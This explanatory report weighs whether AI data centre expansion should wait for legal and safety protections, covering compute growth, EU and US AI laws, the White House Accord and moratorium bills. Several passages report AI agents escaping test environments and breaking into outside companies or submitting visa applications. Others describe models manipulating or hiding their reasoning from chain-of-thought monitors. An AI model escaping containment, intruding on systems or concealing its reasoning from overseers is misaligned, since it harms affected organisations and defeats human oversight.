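# Should AI data centres be expanded before legal and safety protections exist? The arguments on both sides

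## What is being built and how it feeds frontier AI

An AI data centre houses and powers large numbers of the specialised chips that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Companies are building these sites, most of the largest in the United States, faster than governments are passing laws for the AI systems inside them and faster than researchers are finding ways to make those systems safe. People who want construction to wait for legal and safety protections argue that every new site provides computing power for systems that nobody yet knows how to control, so building first amounts to an experiment on the public. Opponents of waiting argue that a country that holds back alone gives its rivals, above all China, an advantage.

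Some calls for restraint now come from within the AI industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had helped shape the petition's wording. The petition concerns AI development rather than data centres, and how closely the two are linked depends on what the data centres are used for.

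### Chips, power and building time

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the buildout through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings running specialised AI hardware with the same owner or operator, so a single "data centre" can be a whole campus.

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia that holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly what 100 American homes use. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot carry away as much heat as the Nvidia rack produces, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes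 the heat to water, which is cooled by chillers or cooling towers outside the building. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

Builders usually state the size of a site in electrical power, because power limits how many chips it can run. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, enough for about ten such racks, or some 700 chips. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 racks and 700,000 chips, or somewhat fewer because each rack draws more than 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a gigawatt with the power used by around a million American homes. Its later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes a comparison that works out at nearer 800,000.

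Data centre power figures may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads and is 20 to 40 per cent higher. A site that its owner advertises at 1 GW may therefore run much less than 1 GW of chips. Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

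Epoch AI found that the large sites it tracked needed 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, though some of those end dates are still projections. It counts from when satellite images or local permits first show land clearing or building, which excludes the months spent finding land and arranging power. It normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the racks. Small sites can be built much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days.

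Large campuses also open in stages. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded no running chips in June 2025, about 130,000 H100-equivalents by late September, 250,000 by December and 510,000 by the following May. If construction had stopped at any point after that summer, the site would still have had a large working data centre.

### Training, experiments and inference

AI companies use computing capacity, which the industry calls "compute", for purposes that include training and inference. To train a model, chips adjust billions of its internal numbers until its outputs fit an enormous body of data. Training a recent frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability so far, takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Inference means running the finished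 model, which takes roughly 100 trillion calculations per response.

Before the final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. This work costs far more than the final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models that it released. They put the final runs' share of this spending at 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

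Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they used only about 5 per cent of the company's compute. This figure is rough because it combines data from two years, but it shows that little of a data centre's work fits the popular picture of a company training its next model.

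One building serves all three purposes because the same chips can handle each of them. An operator can run many workloads at once or divide a site among several customers. Epoch AI lists three users for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Training also now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the better ones, so much of the computing goes to running the model. Very large single sites are especially useful for training because splitting a run across distant locations adds points of failure, though Epoch AI considers such splitting feasible.

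More compute has so far meant more capable models. A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data and run more experiments to find out which methods work. Returns diminish as models grow, so each further improvement of the same size tends to require multiplying the compute used. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

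A larger training run does not always produce a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If so, compute still mattered, but much of it went into finding a better method.

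AI also improves through algorithmic progress, meaning changes in model design, data or training procedure that get more capability out of the same chips. Multiplying the gains from more chips and better methods gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. If a company triples its chips while its researchers halve the calculations needed for a given result, it can do work that would have taken six times the original chips under the old method. Ostrovsky reports that software and hardware improvements are rapidly cutting the cost of any given level of capability, and that developers have spent more than the savings on larger models. Algorithmic progress doesn't require new construction, but it does require experiments that use compute, so the effect of a construction freeze on progress is hard to estimate.

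### The present scale

The campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest electrical capacity of any AI data centre operating in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

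Bigger sites are coming. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. A year before making that forecast, it expected the site to be fully running by September 2027, so projected dates in this field deserve some scepticism.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including buildings, land and cooling. The four biggest builders expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company guidance added up after their third-quarter results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI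 spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

These totals are an imperfect measure of AI construction. They include spending unrelated to AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division, which runs its data centres, accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's third-quarter figure. The totals also leave out other builders, such as Oracle and SpaceXAI. Using a narrower measure, Epoch AI found that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom.

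The companies show no sign of slowing their spending. Amazon told investors that it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion, but only because other firms delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

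Growth rates depend on what one measures:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record computing capacity at a single site | 7 months | about 3.3× |
| Record IT power at a single site | 10 months | about 2.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 9 months | about 2.5× |

All three rows are based on Epoch AI's analyses of the period since 2024. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Dividing the first row by the second shows that calculations per watt grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. An operator can therefore gain compute without drawing more electricity by replacing old chips with new ones.

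The growth affects the national electricity system less than these rates might suggest. Ostrovsky writes that AI uses a few per cent of American power, compared with 12 per cent for air conditioning. But if the trend continues to the end of the decade, American AI data centres could demand 100 GW, not far below the 120 GW that all American industry averaged in 2025.

### Stock and flow

A construction freeze, meaning a halt to building or upgrading data centres, stops new compute from being added each year but leaves existing sites running.

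Suppose a country starts with 100 units of compute and its stock multiplies by two and a half each year, close to the current pace of chip sales. It would have 250 units after one year and 625 after two. If a freeze takes effect after the first year, the country ends the second year with 250 units, or 40 per cent of what it would have had. That is still two and a half times what it started with, and all of it remains available for training, experiments and inference throughout the freeze.

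When the stock grows rapidly, most of it is always new (in the example, 525 of the 625 units date from the last two years), so a freeze removes a great deal of future capacity in a short time. Epoch AI reports that chips shipped in the last two years also make up a large majority of real-world AI compute. Current shipments are also very large relative to the existing stock. Customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count.

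Even during a freeze on data centre expansion, frontier developers could get more compute by renting or buying capacity that others use today. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

### Building, training and releasing

Building a data centre, training a powerful model and releasing it are separate acts, and different people decide on them at different times. Public debate often treats them as one event.

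Building a data centre requires land, power and permits, and it is hard to hide because the cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Local and state authorities can stop construction using their existing powers over land and utilities, and the moratorium bills now before legislatures target this stage. Training happens indoors, on chips that may be used for something else the next day. Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute in a running data centre. Release is a company's decision to let customers use a model or to publish it for anyone to download.

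Each act can stop while the others continue. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a model it had trained but not released, had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports both episodes. Construction continued, and in that same quarter the four biggest builders spent a record $210 billion.

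A company can run a trained model internally, for tests or its own research, long before releasing it to customers. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents got out during an internal cybersecurity test.

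## Which protections exist and when they would be enough

As of 4 December 2026, some legal and safety protections exist, so the demand to hold back construction until they do is based on a premise that is only partly true. The European Union and California have laws on frontier models in force. New York and Illinois have laws that start in January 2027, and the US federal government has a voluntary agreement with six companies. None of these measures limits how much computing capacity a company may build. International declarations on AI, including the one that nearly 90 countries signed in New Delhi in February 2026, are not binding, as an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times points out.

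Whether these protections exist depends on what "exist" means. A law is enacted once a legislature has passed it and it has received any required signature. It is in force once companies have to obey it, which may be years later. It is enforced once an authority checks whether companies comply and acts against those that don't. It is technically effective if obeying it makes models safer. Technical effectiveness is the hardest of the four to establish, because a legislature can require safe models even when nobody can show that a model is safe.

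### The European Union

The EU's AI Act shows how far apart these stages can be. It became law in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began a year later, and the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

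Companies with very capable models must submit them to testing by outside experts, monitor them once they are on the market and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the EU AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described these duties to journalists in Lisbon in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

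So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. In October it was reported to be looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that, as of mid-October, the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and said the Commission could still open investigations, although some headlines already called this an investigation.

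It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model that escapes from a company's internal test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Even if the Commission's view prevails, it could use its powers over internal testing only after something had gone wrong.

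Virkkunen also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Even when a reporting duty is enforced, incidents that the company itself has not noticed can go unreported.

### State laws in the United States

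Three American states have broadly similar laws for the largest frontier developers. The table draws mainly on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, register with the state | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
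| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Checks and penalties | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | New state office oversees developers; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Annual compliance audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it assesses and manages the risks of its models. New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state has opened a registration portal and set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) to run the scheme. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. Connecticut has a narrower law that covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

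The penalties are small for large developers. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to 3 per cent of that, or $600 million, while New York could fine it up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Publicity and the threat of stricter laws may put more pressure on a large developer than the fines do.

These laws leave most safety decisions to the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. California let companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but required them to disclose evidence that officials can check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute,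 also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

On this reasoning, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so it could do everything its drafters wanted without making any model safe. Delaying construction until that evidence exists is a much smaller demand than delaying it until models are safe. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a first step and lists remaining work, including better evaluation, fuller incident reporting and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of developing their successors.

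California has since added two laws on who checks AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November the state published recommendations that would go much further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Independent testing during training would cover the period that the EU's rules largely leave out. California has not enacted these recommendations.

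The federal government could also weaken or displace the state laws. President Trump moved in December 2025 to override state AI laws, and the Justice Department then set up a task force to challenge them in court. The department has since made that work part of a new Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI and protect American technology from misuse. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", but none of this places new safety duties on developers.

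### The federal government

The US government's main measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The companies promised four layers of checks, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and will prevent them from hacking. An internal team will check that these controls work, an external auditor will assess them independently, and a committee of the board will oversee both.

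The Accord is not a law, and no public authority can penalise a company for breaking it. It names no government auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

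On 3 December the White House met the signatories and announced that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a first board committee review by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will therefore soon be able to see whether the companies have set up the promised checks, but it will be harder to judge how good the checks are, because each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards.

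Binding federal rules are possible but not close. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release. In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at about the start of February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, has cited the visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to a government website as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting.

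Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Bills already introduced would require independent audits, incident reports, testing before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting one of them, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any law as uncertain.

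### What developers say about the technical side

All of these measures depend on what companies are technically able to do. An audit can confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework, but the framework protects the public only if its methods work. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026).

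Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means finding out whether it does. According to Pachocki, alignment is difficult because a model has to generalise the values it learns in training to situations unlike anything it was trained on. He describes two main training methods. Developers can reward a model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles, which works in the average case but depends on which situations the training covered. They can also build on the decent patterns of thought that a model picks up from human writing, but hard training towards difficult goals can teach the model to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

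No satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalise, and Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to watch what models do. OpenAI's main method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

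OpenAI's tests indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. Pachocki hopes to improve the method, partly by training monitors that directly examine a model's internal workings. But he expects limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

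He wants companies' voluntary commitments turned into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. This is narrower than a call to stop. He says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous uses of AI. He also says that progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI, which suggests that halting all frontier work would slow safety research too.

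Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one. Axios quoted his post in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

These statements are good evidence about the state of the science, because both men know their companies' unpublished work and neither company gains an obvious commercial advantage from admitting that it cannot fully control its products. They are weaker evidence about which rules the companies would accept. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

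### Could waiting for proof of safety last forever?

If a state halted data centre construction until protections exist, the length of the halt would depend on what counts as protection. If an enacted law is enough, California could end its halt the day it began. If the law has to be in force, New York and Illinois would wait until January. It would take longer to judge whether the law is being enforced, since regulators need time to find breaches and act on them. If the protections have to be technically effective, nobody can say when the halt would end.

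Critics of an AI pause were already arguing in 2023 that a pause lasting until developers prove advanced AI is safe may never end. Many researchers worry most about a model that hides its intentions even under close examination, and no ordinary test can rule that out. Without a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally, developers could not prove safety within a few months and might not manage it for decades.

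A long pause could also become harder to lift. During a halt to training, chips and research methods may accumulate that developers cannot fully use, a build-up known as overhang. Lifting the halt could then cause a sudden jump in capability, and officials who feared that jump might keep extending the pause. A construction freeze would create less overhang in the country that adopted it, because training could continue in existing data centres.

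Critics also point to moratoriums that outlived their original purpose. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. But scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on certain genetic engineering experiments fairly soon, once they had agreed on safety rules. The nuclear powers' voluntary pause in weapons testing, begun in 1958, collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. It is still sometimes cited as a temporary halt that became permanent, because a treaty banned most tests in 1963.

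Pachocki's essay supports the objection's premise that proof is a long way off, but it weakens another part of the argument. The 2023 version also relied on optimism about the technology, because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality well and a long delay therefore seemed to give up a lot for little benefit. That optimism is harder to maintain when OpenAI's own chief scientist says that alignment may not keep pace with capability.

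Supporters of a pause can avoid an endless wait by setting a fixed term. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* reports that New York's governor has paused state environmental permits for large data centres for one year. When a fixed term ends, construction resumes unless officials extend the halt, as the German case shows they sometimes do. The term may also end before protections are in place, in which case the pause will only have delayed construction.

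Another way is to replace proof with a standard that a company can meet. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines when the evidence meets a set standard, without demanding certainty. For frontier AI, a legislature could require that an outside auditor has tested the developer's controls, that incident reporting works and that the company has shown it can shut a model down. Developers could meet these conditions within a foreseeable time, and officials could check them. California's recommendations are broadly in line with this approach, but neither California nor the companies behind the Accord have yet written the standards.

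It is still hard to choose what to measure. Audits, incident reports and shutdown drills are measurable because they concern what a company does. Pachocki's central requirement is that a model keep its values whether or not it believes people are watching, but people are always watching during a test. A legislature could ensure that the wait ends by combining a measurable standard with an expiry date, but it would then have to let construction resume without knowing whether the models meet Pachocki's requirement.

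## What proposals to halt construction would stop, and what would end the halt

Most American measures to halt data centre construction would end once a state has dealt with electricity bills, water and local planning. The main exception is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the US Senate that would halt construction until Congress passes laws on AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it on 25 March 2026.

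The bill's sponsors want to slow AI down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Sanders's Senate office, describes the bill as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill's opening findings quote warnings from industry leaders and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite a March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The bill responds to the same concern but would halt construction instead of training.

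### Which sites the federal bill covers

The bill treats all the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on connected sites, as a single data centre if the same company owns, operates or controls them. A data centre counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It also counts if it has a capacity above 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

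The 20 MW minimum applies only to the hardware test. A smaller site still counts if its operator uses it for AI at scale, and the bill does not define "at scale".

The hardware test does not mention AI. Its 20-kilowatt threshold is about twice what an ordinary rack draws and a fifth of what Nvidia's AI rack draws, so it covers dense computing of any kind. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would count if it exceeded 20 MW, and so would a cryptocurrency mine. The bill has no exemption for research, medicine or education. Because the test is this broad, an owner cannot escape it by claiming to run something other than AI.

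### What would have to stop

For any site that meets either test, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed". Three examples show how much that covers.

A company might want a 15 MW cluster for training models, which is enough power for about 150 Nvidia racks, or some 10,000 GPUs. The cluster is too small for the hardware test, so whether the halt covers it depends on the meaning of "at scale". Frontier training runs use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but a company training models on 10,000 would struggle to argue that this is small. If the cluster already exists, the company could keep using it but could not enlarge it. It is less clear whether the halt covers a new cluster, because the use test applies to sites that "are used" for AI, and an unbuilt site is not yet in use. A court would probably include intended use, since the use test would otherwise never apply to new construction,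 but a developer could contest this.

If a 100 MW liquid-cooled site were half built when the bill became law, work would have to stop that day, because the site clearly meets the hardware test and the bill uses the word "proceed". The bill makes no exception for projects that already have permits, signed contracts or billions of dollars in funding. The operator could keep running any part of the site that was already in operation.

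The operator of an existing site may want to replace its chips with newer ones. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of the data centre, so replacing old racks with faster ones looks like an upgrade, while replacing a broken chip with an identical one looks like a repair. It is less clear what an operator could do if the original chip is no longer sold and the only replacement is faster. If operators could fit faster chips, they could keep adding compute in their existing buildings throughout the halt.

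Officials might struggle to detect a chip replacement. The bill requires the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering matters such as energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The reports need not state how many chips a site has, how much computing those chips can do or who uses them. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium.

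### What would end the federal halt

Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet conditions in three areas.

The safety condition calls for the federal government to review and approve AI products before companies release them. The review is meant to ensure that products are "safe and effective", a phrase familiar from American drug regulation, and that they don't threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". No American law now requires such approval for frontier models. Congress would only have to enact the requirement to meet the condition, so the halt could end before the government had approved any products or decided how to judge them.

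This condition also covers only release, so a law could satisfy it without applying to internal tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The economic condition is that workers share in the gains from AI and robotics. Congress would need policies that prevent AI from displacing workers and give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. The bill doesn't specify how much displacement would be too much or how large the public's share should be.

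The remaining conditions apply to data centres that companies build or upgrade after the halt. These sites must not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change. They must receive no government subsidy and must create union jobs with strong labour standards. Affected communities must be able to reject them. Officials could easily check whether a site receives a subsidy. The climate condition is much harder to meet if Congress takes it literally, because any site that burns gas adds to emissions.

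The halt would end only when all of these conditions were met. If Congress passed only a strict AI safety law, construction would remain halted until Congress also dealt with jobs, wealth, bills and subsidies. Someone who wants construction to wait only for AI safety rules would therefore get a longer halt than they asked for.

The new laws must also contain a provision that expressly ends the moratorium. No court or agency could end it by deciding that the conditions had been met, which would avoid years of litigation over what "safe and effective" requires. But the conditions are less binding than they look, because a later majority in Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

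The bill has no expiry date, so the halt would continue for as long as Congress failed to agree. Supporters can argue that this would give companies that want to build a reason to help pass the laws. But those companies could also try to repeal the moratorium, and opponents of the AI industry would have a reason to block any compromise.

### The ban on exporting computing hardware

If one country halts construction, companies could move it to places that still allow it. The bill tries to prevent this with an export ban. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale training or use of AI models, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. The ban would cover chips and anything containing them, including computers, networking equipment and data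 storage. It would also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

Hardly any country would qualify at first. The EU has one of the strictest AI laws in force, but it doesn't require companies to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model or to share their wealth with the public. The United States would not yet have the laws it was demanding of other countries. In practice, the bill would therefore start as close to a worldwide ban on exports of American AI hardware, affecting allies as well as China.

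Even if Congress ended the construction moratorium at home, the export ban would still apply to each foreign country until that country passed comparable laws. The sponsors present the ban as a way to stop a global race, while President Trump and technology companies argue that restricting the industry helps China.

### New York and Maine

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used her existing powers over permits to sign an executive order that stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits to new or expanded data centres able to use 50 MW or more. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the order applies only to projects whose applications were still incomplete and does not affect local permits. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including Empire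 AI, a research consortium that Hochul launched.

The order would treat the three examples differently from the federal bill. The 15 MW cluster is too small to be covered. The half-built 100 MW site could go ahead if it already had its state permits, and an operator replacing chips in an existing building would probably need no new permit. The order probably does affect a 500 MW data centre planned for an industrial park in Genesee County, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*.

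Hochul calls the halt a one-year pause, but *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), from Foley & Lardner, points out that the order contains no fixed deadline. The halt lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes an environmental impact statement on data centres in general, covering the grid, water, air quality and host communities. *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, an announcement from Hochul's office, says that this will take up to a year and that projects can proceed once the state has settled its standards. A delay in the study would prolong the halt.

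The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. The *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop the state's environment department from approving data centres of 20 MW or more for one year. It exempts sites where construction has begun by the day the halt takes effect, as well as renewals and changes to existing permits. It would also create separate electricity and water rates so that large data centres pay the costs they cause, and it would require a public hearing at least three months before any new approval.

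Unlike the order, the bill sets a fixed term for the halt, which may end before the study is ready. The environment department would have up to 18 months to finish its report on the effects of data centres. If the halt took effect on signing, the state could start issuing permits again six months before the report was due.

Governor Hochul must sign or veto the bill by the end of the year. WAMC reported on 25 November that she had not yet acted on it (*WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ expects a veto because her order already does much of what the bill would do (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). A veto would leave that order in place.

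Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. According to an AP story published by KIRO 7, the moratorium would have blocked a proposed data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

### The Texas pauses

Texas matters far more than New York to the national buildout, and its first halts came from its Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In August 2026 he ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and paused new connections until the audit was finished. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres until ERCOT completed its review. The regulator handles air pollution and construction stormwater permits, so this second order also affected developers who planned to generate their own power.

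In October two campaign groups found that the regulator was still approving some construction permits for data centres despite the permit pause. The regulator then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint from the Texas Tribune.

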